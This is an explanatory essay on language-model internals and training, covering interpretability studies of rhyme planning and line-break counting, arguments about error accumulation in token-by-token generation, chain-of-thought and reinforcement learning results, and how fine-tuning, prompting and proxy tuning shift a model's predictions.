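When a model has just finished the first line of a couplet, its next-token distribution covers only the first word of the second line. The model could write that line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could represent a candidate rhyming word from the start and choose the other words to suit it. In principle, both methods could produce the same couplets with the same probabilities.

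Next-token training can favor the second method. Poets usually have an ending in mind when they write a line, so the ending influences the words in the middle. A network that represents likely endings early can predict those words better, which lowers its loss.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the newline token between the two lines. Suppressing the "rabbit" features shifted the ending to "habit" and changed the words leading up to it, including "like". Adding a feature for "green" made the model write lines that end in "green", even though it doesn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot example, the intervention had an effect at the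 newline but not at the other tokens they tried.

They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or their 30 million features may not have included the planned word. The July 2026 study, which used a different technique, reports a similar case in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After a line ending in "night", the model wrote of "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in its internal vectors changed the phrase to "the morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

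Outsiders cannot repeat experiments on a company's private models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, therefore tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a much cheaper method. They collected first lines from ten rhyme families and averaged the internal vectors at the end of the line for each family. The difference between two averages is a "steering vector":

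$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{h}_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar{h}_{\text{old rhyme}}\right)$$

Adding *s* at a single token before the second line begins made most models produce the new rhyme about as often as they normally produce the correct rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

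Steering at the last word of the first line may make the network treat "wing" as if it were "night", and a model that improvises would then rhyme with "night" too, so this result alone would not show planning. The words between the two rhyming words provide better evidence. Maar and colleagues took each second line, removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model fill in the missing word. All 23 models chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line already favored that rhyme. When they steered answers to questions from nouns that take "an" to nouns that take "a", the models' choice of article also shifted before the noun appeared.

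### Readable plans and working plans

Many earlier studies looked for plans by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a later word from the model's internal vectors. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a probe can succeed even when there is no plan. For example, it is easy to predict the later output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although the program doesn't plan. They say a model is planning only if an internal representation causes it both to produce the later word and to write a context that suits that word.

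By this standard, they found planning in a very small task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next token should be "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant". Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a" on such items, while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that required it. Turning off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. On items that models had got wrong, making the planning features five times as strong made "an" much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

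Hanna and Ameisen's results on planning in couplets were mostly negative. Steering changed the rhyme in the larger models and altered the middle of the line, but the altered middle did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. Typically, features that detect the approaching end of a line made the network attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound from there. This happened rather late for planning. Maar and colleagues, however, had found preparation in every model. A difference between the tests may explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, which could hide a modest contribution from the rest of the line, whereas Maar and colleagues removed everything except the line.

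Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the information a probe can decode from a model with the information the model uses. In ordinary text, their probes were less accurate the further ahead the predicted token was, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the newline predicted the rhyme word far better than that, even though it was also about eight tokens away on average. The signal at the newline grew with model size in all three families tested (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3).

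They then ran a model on a couplet with a different rhyme, copied its internal vector at the newline, and pasted it into the original run. In Gemma 3 27B, pasting at the best layer made 63 per cent of the second lines follow the new rhyme. Five attention heads, units that each compute their own attention weights, carried nearly all of this effect. The same operation had almost no effect in every other model, including Llama 3.1 70B, although the rhyme could also be read from the vector at the newline in the largest Qwen and Llama models. Those models still relied on the vector at the rhyme word itself. For example, pasting the vector for "fear" over the one for "fright" led to a second line ending in "someone would appear". The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has an uncertainty range of 48 to 78 per cent, but the difference between Gemma and the other models is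 much larger than that uncertainty.

Very small models seem to have no plan at the newline. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude 3.5 Haiku result on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding features for a new rhyme worked only right next to where the rhyme word was due. Replacing the entire internal state at the newline changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without any intervention. Jacopin reads this as a limit on where the earlier finding applies rather than a refutation.

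These experiments suggest that language models plan only a short way ahead, and some more than others. Some represent a specific ending before they write a line, while others keep referring back to the sound they must match, and a model's size alone does not determine which it does. Even the second group does much more than look up which words follow the last few.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

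Line breaks are common in training text. Old emails, source code and court rulings often start a new line before reaching a fixed number of characters. To predict the break, a model needs the length of the current line in characters, but its input is a list of token numbers that doesn't include their lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting breaks in the right places with high probability.

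In their main example the lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop the word needs ten characters. If *k* is the line width, *i* the current count and *j* the length of what comes next, the rule is to break the line when

$$j > k - i$$

which is true here, since 10 is more than 8. The model gave the newline a probability of 0.79.

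Attention heads in the first layer estimate the number of characters since the last newline from the number of tokens and an average token length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate. The average vectors for the 150 possible counts lie along a twisting curve, almost all of it within six dimensions. This keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without the enormous values that storing the count as a single growing number would require.

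Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines, which the network stores at the newline tokens. They rotate one curve against the other so that the dot product of query and key is large when the count is slightly below the width. One such head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the network combines several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, a feature that promotes "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching edge both feed into a third, which raises the logit of the newline and lowers that of "aluminum". The network therefore computes a likely next word and uses it to predict a newline instead.

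The interventions fit this account. Swapping in the average vector for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions made predictions much worse when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise.

The researchers also used the mechanism to find a new way to make the prediction fail. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the example without changing the line's length drew attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols.

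Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the network combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles several possible next words of different lengths. But the part they traced involves much more than word frequencies, because the right prediction depends on the total length of perhaps a dozen tokens and on where earlier lines ended.

### What these methods can miss

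Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Their method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can follow the information that attention moves but can't explain why the network attended where it did.

A successful intervention shows that a state *can* steer the output, but it may do so by putting the network in a condition that never arises naturally. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma 3 27B normally uses the rhyme information at the newline or only responds to it when someone inserts it. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the information may be spread over several components. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the output of any single attention head had no measurable effect, but replacing the outputs of five together had a large one.

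A tool can also miss something a model is computing, so an empty readout is poor evidence that the computation is absent. In a follow-up to the line-break study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looked for the character count in its ranked lists of tokens. While the model was wrapping text, the lists contained no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. The network evidently had the count in both cases, but this method could detect it only when the model had to report it or reason with it.

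### What passes from one token to the next

If a model represents "rabbit" at the newline, that information has to last until the end of the line. It does so through attention. Besides a key, each layer computes a value from the vector $h_i$ at every position, and attention mixes these values using its weights $a_{ti}$:

$$k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

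Serving software stores the keys and values in the key-value cache. For Llama 3.1 70B, this cache holds 163,840 numbers for each token of text.

In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that use this store for rhymes. Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and the newline after it, but the information they retrieve affects the prediction mainly near the end of that second line. In four examples, copying the output of only these two heads from a steered run into a normal one reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect.

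The cache looks like a private memory that runs alongside the text, and in a sense it is one, because none of it appears on the screen. But it contains nothing that the text and the weights do not already determine. Attention uses only current and earlier tokens, so the vector at layer ℓ and position *i* is a fixed function of the tokens up to that point:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell(w_1, \dots, w_i)$$

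The network computes the keys and values from these vectors. If the server deletes the cache halfway through the couplet, the network can rebuild it from the words so far, and the features for "rabbit" and "habit" will be active at the newline again. Another machine with the same weights and the same text would get the same result, apart from rounding.

The sampled token is therefore the only new information that enters at each step. It is usually a small amount. Picking one of 128,000 tokens can supply at most 17 bits, and the draw among "mat", "floor" and "moon" supplies about one bit on average. With greedy decoding nothing new enters at all. (Some experimental designs also feed internal states forward directly, without a token in between.)

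An internal plan is one of the steps the network uses to compute the next-token distribution from the text so far, but the sampler may still draw a word that doesn't fit "rabbit".

### What the distribution settles

If two networks gave exactly the same next-token distribution after every text, then with the same sampler they would write any given text with the same probability. Nobody could tell them apart by talking to them, even if only one of them planned its rhymes in advance. In this sense the distribution completely determines a model's behaviour, and hidden states can affect the text only by changing the distribution.

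In practice, people see a model's predictions only for the texts they try, a negligible share of the 10<sup>4699</sup> possible texts, and must guess the rest. Knowing the mechanism helps them guess better. For example, without the finding about attention heads that count, few people would have thought to test whether "@@" disturbs the model's prediction of a line break in ordinary prose.

The mechanism also affects what happens when further training changes a language model's weights. One wrong entry in the list of 10,000 sums makes one answer wrong, whereas losing the rule for carrying makes 4,500 of the other program's answers wrong, even though the two programs gave identical answers before they were changed.

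## Does producing one token at a time limit what a model can do?

Sampled tokens are never removed, so a language model has to write a program or a proof by adding to what it has already written. Critics have argued that small errors must then accumulate until a long answer is almost certainly wrong. They have also argued that one forward pass contains too little computation for hard problems, and that training on finished text can teach a model to continue a good answer without teaching it to begin one.

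### Do errors pile up?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the case about errors in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Every token has some chance of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is *e* each time and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens never leaves the set is

$$P(\text{no error}) = (1-e)^n$$

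With an error rate of 1 per cent, a 100-token answer is flawless 37 per cent of the time. For a 1,000-token answer the probability is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004. Reducing the error rate to 0.1 per cent only postpones the problem, because the probability still halves about every 700 tokens instead of every 70. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" but kept the conclusion. In September 2025 LeCun told a seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. (An autoregressive model generates each token from the ones before it.)

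The algebra is correct, so whether the argument holds depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three of them: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be undone.

The error rate almost certainly varies from token to token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement in which only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. The rest are largely determined by grammar and the words just before them. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1 per cent risk of error and the others carry none, the whole answer is correct about 40 per cent of the time. That chance still falls exponentially with length if the number of risky tokens grows in proportion to the length. Arbuzov and colleagues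 suppose that the number grows more slowly, since even a book depends on a limited number of key decisions, but they have not measured this directly.

Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3 32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of getting every total right fell below one half within 15 turns. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted into the conversation, the lower the accuracy was at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. They suspect that next-token training is the cause, because a text with many mistakes is likely to contain more.

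Earlier mistakes did not affect the accuracy of models that reason in writing before they answer. These models could also do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not manage four additions in one turn, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed over 2,100.

The argument depends most on the assumption that no error can be undone. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally states this as the claim that extending two texts never brings them closer together. This holds by definition if a correct answer has to match a reference text token by token, but few tasks require that. For example, a model that writes "17 × 6 = 112, no, 102" still reaches the right answer after producing a wrong token.

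Miranda suggests a model with two states instead. At each token, a text on the right track leaves it with probability *e*, and a text that has gone wrong returns with probability *r*. In the long run, the share of time on the right track is

$$\frac{r}{e + r}$$

If *e* is 0.01 and *r* is 0.1, this is 91 per cent, however long the text gets. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test and gives no measured values for *r*. However, long outputs from 2026 show that recovery happens on a large scale.

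In August, an unreleased version of Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the model first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. It then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, 13 of which only checked the others' arguments. The work took 31 million output tokens. To have an even chance of writing that much without an error, a model would need an error rate below one in 45 million tokens. Claude clearly made errors far more often than that, but the failed ideas did not end up in the proof.

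On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library ran several independent checkers and certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, a text of that length would be free of errors about once in 24 million attempts.

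The proof took months of repeated work under an expert's guidance rather than coming out in one unbroken run, according to a Quanta Magazine account summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The same account contrasts it with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

Checking each step and redoing the failures can greatly reduce the number of attempts a long task takes. Suppose a proof has 1,000 parts, and each attempt at a part has an even chance of being right. A model that writes all the parts without checking succeeds about once in 10<sup>301</sup> tries. If a program checks each part and the model redoes the ones that fail, the whole proof takes about 2,000 attempts at single parts. LeCun's formula assumes that nothing is checked and that any mistake ruins the result, so it doesn't apply to a system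 that tests its work and tries again, even though that system also produces one token at a time.

### What one forward pass cannot compute

LeCun also objected in the same interview that a network spends the same amount of computation on every token, so a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one if the answers are equally long.

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can do in a single forward pass. For example, suppose there are five cups in a row with a ball under one of them, and a written list of swaps, such as "first and fourth". A person can follow a list of any length by updating the ball's position after each swap. A transformer that has to name the final cup immediately must process the entire list in one pass through its layers.

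William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth, with numbers of limited precision, can compute in one pass only what a class of shallow, highly parallel circuits can. If a standard assumption in complexity theory holds, those circuits cannot follow arbitrarily long lists of swaps. Adding layers lets a transformer handle longer lists but does not remove the limit.

Some long calculations have shortcuts that avoid this problem. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. One can compute it bit by bit, but Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* that a shallow transformer can compute it for a string of any length. Attention adds up the bits, and a small feedforward network determines whether the total is odd. In the cup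 problem, the order of the swaps matters, so counting them doesn't help.

A model can overcome this limit by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written as tokens before the answer. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each forward pass has to process only one swap. This helps because results inside the network move only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result in the last layer at one position can reach the first layer at the next position only as a token. With greedy decoding, this token adds no new information, but it lets the next pass start from the result instead of computing it again.

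Merrill and Sabharwal, along with other groups, also showed that a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can simulate any circuit of polynomial size, as Tsilivis and colleagues summarise the results. The number of logic gates in such a circuit grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Roughly, each forward pass looks up one gate's inputs, combines them, and writes the gate's output. LeCun's premise is still true, but the total computation grows with the number of tokens, as he also said, and a model can write more tokens for a harder question.

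Even a very crude network gains this power. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studied linear predictors, which give each possible token a weighted sum of the inputs as its score and pick the highest. A single step of this kind cannot even compute "exactly one of these two bits is 1". With one intermediate token it can. Let the model first write *z* = 1 if both bits are 1, and *z* = 0 otherwise. It then writes 1 if

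$$x_1 + x_2 - 2z \ge 1$$

and 0 otherwise. For the inputs 1 and 1, the sum is 0 and the answer is 0, as it should be. For 1 and 0, the sum is 1 and the answer is 1. Choosing a definite token between the two sums makes the difference, because a chain of weighted sums without such choices would just be another weighted sum.

Malach proves that linear predictors can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, given training data that includes the intermediate steps. In one experiment, a network without attention learned four-digit multiplication from examples that included the working. It got 96.9 per cent of new problems exactly right, compared with 5.3 per cent for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

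How easily a model learns a task can depend on how many of the intermediate steps its training data includes. Malach defines a task's length complexity as the fewest intermediate tokens a given class of models needs to compute it. For the parity of some chosen subset of *n* bits, linear predictors need on the order of log *n* tokens. Models that can combine *k* bits in one step can compute it in about *n*/*k* tokens, but the computation needed to learn each step grows exponentially with *k*. Ordinary text skips many steps, which can make a task much harder to learn, even for a model that could in principle carry it out.

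### When training never finds the first step

The debate about accumulating errors assumes that the model predicts each next token well when the text so far is correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) question this assumption in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They argue that training can fail to produce good predictions because the network is given the true preceding text at every position. A program that detects mistakes and backtracks can rescue the answer if a model has learned good predictions and slips while generating, but not if it never learned them.

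The test is a simple puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to find the one that ends at a given goal. The input lists the links in random order, for example 31→8, 12→40, 7→31, 40→5, 8→66 and 7→12, with 7 as the start and 66 as the goal. The correct answer is 7, 31, 8, 66. It is easy to find by working backwards, because only 8 leads to 66, only 31 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 31.

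During training, the network can learn an easier way to predict most of the answer. When it has to predict 8, its input already contains 31, so it can find the link that begins with 31 and copy the other end. It can predict 66 the same way. Only the choice between 31 and 12 at the start requires looking ahead, and once the network has learned to copy from the links, that token is the only one that can still train it to look ahead.

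Predicting a single token gives the model little to learn from here, because tracing a path backwards takes several operations in a row and the prediction is right only if all of them are right. With ten candidate operations at each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and almost all the wrong ones would do no better than guessing. Gradient descent works by small improvements, but getting four of the five steps right doesn't improve the prediction.

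Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different design, on up to 200,000 such puzzles. The networks fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same size they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

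Writing the answer backwards solved the problem, even for networks trained from scratch. The network then begins with the goal, which the input names, and every later step is a simple lookup. This is still next-token prediction, so the failure comes from combining that objective with an order in which the first token depends on later ones. The researchers also replaced the given answer with meaningless filler tokens during training, which makes the copying trick impossible. That worked on some of the easier puzzles, but on most puzzles the networks couldn't fit even the training examples.

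Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same failure would affect story-writing, where an author may need to settle the backstory before writing the conflict, even though the conflict appears first in the story. Later evidence on rhyme suggests that the failure is not general, since some models represent a rhyme word before they write the line leading to it. Models may learn to plan more gradually from ordinary text than from the puzzle, because even a partial plan reduces the loss on ordinary text.

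### What rewards add

Tsilivis and colleagues studied another case in which a model learns too slowly from next-token training, and showed how reinforcement learning can help. They trained small transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits from a mixture of short answers, which gave only the result, and long answers, which gave the parity after each bit. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the short answer would be 1 and the long answer would be 1, 1, 0, 1.

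The networks learned the long answers quickly, because each step combines only two bits, but they did not learn the short ones. A shallow transformer can represent parity, as explained above, but finding the right weights from answers that leave out the steps seems to take an impractical number of examples. The networks also learned how common each kind of answer was. When a quarter of the training answers were long, they wrote a long, correct answer a quarter of the time and guessed a short one the rest of the time, so they were right 62.5 per cent of the time overall.

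Under greedy decoding, the same networks did no better than chance after more than 12 million examples. The reason is a near miss in the next-token distribution. A long answer always begins with the first input bit, and a guessed short answer begins with it half the time. If *p* is the share of long answers, then after that first token

$$P(\text{continue}) = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

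When *p* is a quarter, the probability of continuing is 0.4 and the probability of stopping is 0.6, so greedy decoding always stops and gives the first bit as its answer. It continues only when *p* is above one third, and the trained transformers changed their behaviour at about that value.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning that the researchers used, the network writes answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and next-token training continues on the rest. Of 1,000 answers, about 250 are long and correct, 375 are short and correct by luck, and 375 are wrong. Of the 625 correct answers, 40 per cent are long. This is above the one-third threshold, so after one round of training, the network should write out the steps and get the parity right under greedy decoding. Each round doubles the ratio of long answers to short ones, so six rounds would be enough even if only 1 per cent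 of the original answers were long.

For linear predictors, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this works unless long answers are exponentially rare. The transformers' accuracy rose from chance to 100 per cent after reinforcement learning on very few examples, although it could fail if it started too early in training. The answers also grew from one token to 50. The reward did not depend on length, but long answers were right more often and so became more common.

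The same pattern appeared in a less artificial setting, when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5 per cent of which came with worked solutions. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a version trained on worked solutions for every problem. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that version's level and then beyond it, with solutions that no longer resembled the training examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that these later gains draw on what the model learned before fine-tuning. The parity result cannot explain them, because in that experiment the network could already write correct long answers before it received any reward.

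## What does fine-tuning on examples change?

In supervised fine-tuning, a typical training text is an instruction followed by a good response, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, but developers usually average it only over the tokens of the response. The model is then not trained to predict the instruction, though the instruction still affects every prediction in the response because it is part of the context.

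Fine-tuning on examples changes the model's weights but not the steps of a forward pass. The resulting probabilities estimate how the people who wrote the examples would continue a response, rather than how text in general continues.

How much an example changes the model depends on what the model already predicted. At a single position, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit of token *v* is

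$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = P(v) - y_v$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. After "the cat sat on the", the model gave "floor" a probability of 0.259. If the example goes on with "floor", the slope is −0.741 for "floor", 0.705 for "mat" and 0.035 for "moon". Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises the logit of "floor" and lowers the other two. If "floor" had already had a probability of 0.99, the push would have been only 0.01. Tuning therefore acts mainly where the base model gave the example's token a low probability. All contexts share the same weights, so a few thousand examples also change the answers to questions that appear in none of them.

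### From continuing a question to answering it

In an article in The Argument, Kelsey Piper describes asking base GPT-2 about the president in 1880. The model continued the question with "and the first president ever to resign under fire" instead of answering it. When given the harder request for an answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 continued with a rambling passage about a Mrs Taylor and her letters. A tuned model wrote a clumsy poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president that year, although its training text probably contained few, if any, requests like this answered with poems.

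The base model's reply is a reasonable prediction, because in ordinary text something other than the answer often follows a question, such as the next question on a quiz sheet. But a modern chatbot is also much larger than GPT-2 and has usually had preference training, so measuring the effect of tuning requires comparing a base model with a tuned version of the same network.

### Where the distribution moves

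*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The chat version answered 1,000 instructions with greedy decoding. At each position in the answers, the researchers gave the base version the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat version had chosen. They call a position unshifted if the base version ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

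The base version ranked the chat version's token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 per cent. In one answer, the key word "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the dog were at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens mostly reflected style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and were more common near the start of an answer. Llama 2's chat version had also received preference training, but Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had only supervised fine-tuning, had similarly low shares of shifted positions.

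Lin and colleagues see this as strong support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model gets its knowledge from the first stage of training and that tuning mainly teaches it a style. However, the percentages overstate how alike the two models are, because the base model was always given the chat model's text. A greedy base model that agrees at 77.7 per cent of positions would, when generating its own text, write a different token within about five tokens on average, and its context would differ from then on. The ranks also don't capture changes in confidence, so a token whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.99 counts as unshifted if it was already in first place.

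In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used the same method to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They turned programming problems into everyday word problems and trained models on them, either with worked solutions or with rewards for correct answers.

| Training | Unshifted (%) | Marginal (%) | Shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat (supervised and preference training) | 77.7 | 14.5 | 7.8 |
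| Supervised fine-tuning, 2026 | 78.9 | 15.6 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2026 | 95.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

After supervised fine-tuning, many of the shifted words came from the phrasing of the examples, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". After reinforcement learning, the few shifted words had more to do with calculation, such as "count" and "sum". One likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning used worked solutions that another model had written in a style unfamiliar to the network, whereas reinforcement learning used the network's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning also involved more training, with about 1,500 steps compared with 190 reinforcement learning steps at a fifth of the learning rate. The starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, so these shifts add to earlier ones.

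Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, found the same contrast in Qwen2.5 32B. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distribution at many more positions and more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three. They also compared the weights themselves, this time with equal amounts of data and equal numbers of steps, using the ratio

$$\sigma = \frac{\sum |W - W'|}{\sum |W| + \sum |W'|}$$

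where *W* and *W′* are the weights before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning gave 0.00347, which means that the average change was about 0.7 per cent of the average size of a weight. Reinforcement learning gave 0.00143. In a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the supervised figure was seven times the other.

A larger shift in a model's predictions does not necessarily bring a larger improvement. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3 4B's average mathematics score by 0.8 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 4.8 points.

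### A few examples in the prompt

If tuning mostly changes how answers begin and how they are organised, a suitable prompt might do much the same. Tuning changes the weights from θ to θ′, whereas putting examples *e* before the instruction *x* leaves the weights alone and changes the context. The prompt is a full substitute to the extent that

$$P_{\theta}(w \mid e, x) \approx P_{\theta'}(w \mid x)$$

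Lin and colleagues tested this with a 1,011-token prompt containing a description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges. The sample responses restate the question, list their points and end with a friendly summary. After three exchanges like this, the most likely continuation of the document is a fourth in the same style.

GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and depth, and ChatGPT scored their safety. The base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with only a simple template, 4.62 with a single example, and 4.74 with the three examples, slightly above the official chat version's 4.67. Mistral 7B with the prompt also scored higher than its tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44, but the weaker Llama 2 7B scored lower than its tuned version, 4.33 to 4.47.

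These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because they partly reflect the polish that the sample responses demonstrate. Even with the prompt, the open models were well behind OpenAI's at coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues say that models may still need tuning for such tasks and for work as agents. Increasing the number of examples from three to eight raised the safety score of Llama 2 7B from 4.29 to 4.97 but lowered its other five scores.

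A prompt has the advantage that it cannot damage the weights. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the tuned Mistral model answered no, while the base model with the prompt correctly answered Meta. Fine-tuning can cause much larger losses. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on one set of instructions cut Llama 13B's score on a collection of reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on programming problems without rewriting them as stories, and its average mathematics score fell from 64.2 to 43.4. Scores alone can't show whether such training erases an ability or only makes the model less likely to use it.

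### Adding a small model's tuning to a large one

Another way to get the effect of tuning without changing a large model's weights is to borrow it from a small model. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, run three models on the same text at every step: a large base model, a small base model and a tuned version of the small one. They then add the difference between the two small models to the large model's logits:

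$$z = z_{\text{large}} + \left(z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, base}}\right)$$

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, as *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) explains, so this rule multiplies each of the large model's probabilities by the factor by which tuning changed the small model's:

$$\tilde{P}(v) \propto P_{\text{large}}(v) \cdot \frac{Q_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{Q_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

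Suppose the text so far is "Who was the president in 1880?" and the only possible next tokens are "Rutherford", "James" and "Who", the last of which would begin another question. The large base model gives them logits of 2, 1 and 3, so "Who" leads with a probability of 0.67. The small base model gives 0, 0 and 2, and its tuned version gives 2, 2 and 0. Tuning therefore changed the small model's logits by 2, 2 and −2. Adding these changes to the large model's logits gives 4, 3 and 1, so "Rutherford" now leads with 0.71 and "Who" falls to 0.04. Both small models give "Rutherford" and "James" equal logits, so their difference only makes an answer more likely than another question, and the preference for "Rutherford" over "James" comes from the large model.

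Liu and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model. The small tuned model was the chat version for instructions and mathematics, and for coding it was a version trained further on code.

| Model | Preferred responses to instructions (%) | School mathematics (%) | Coding, solved within ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 62.0 |
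| 7B tuned | 82.5 | 23.0 | 68.9 |
| 70B base plus the difference | 88.0 | 32.0 | 70.7 |
| 70B tuned directly | 90.4 | 51.8 | 89.2 |

On average across five measures of chat behaviour, the method closed 88 per cent of the gap between the 70B base model and its chat version, but in mathematics it closed only 53 per cent. In coding, the steered large model was barely better than the small tuned one, and a steered 13B model was worse. The method seems to transfer the habit of answering better than it transfers specialised skill. On a test of common misconceptions, the steered 70B model was more truthful than the directly tuned one, at 92.3 per cent against 85.8, perhaps because the directly tuned model had lost some knowledge during tuning.

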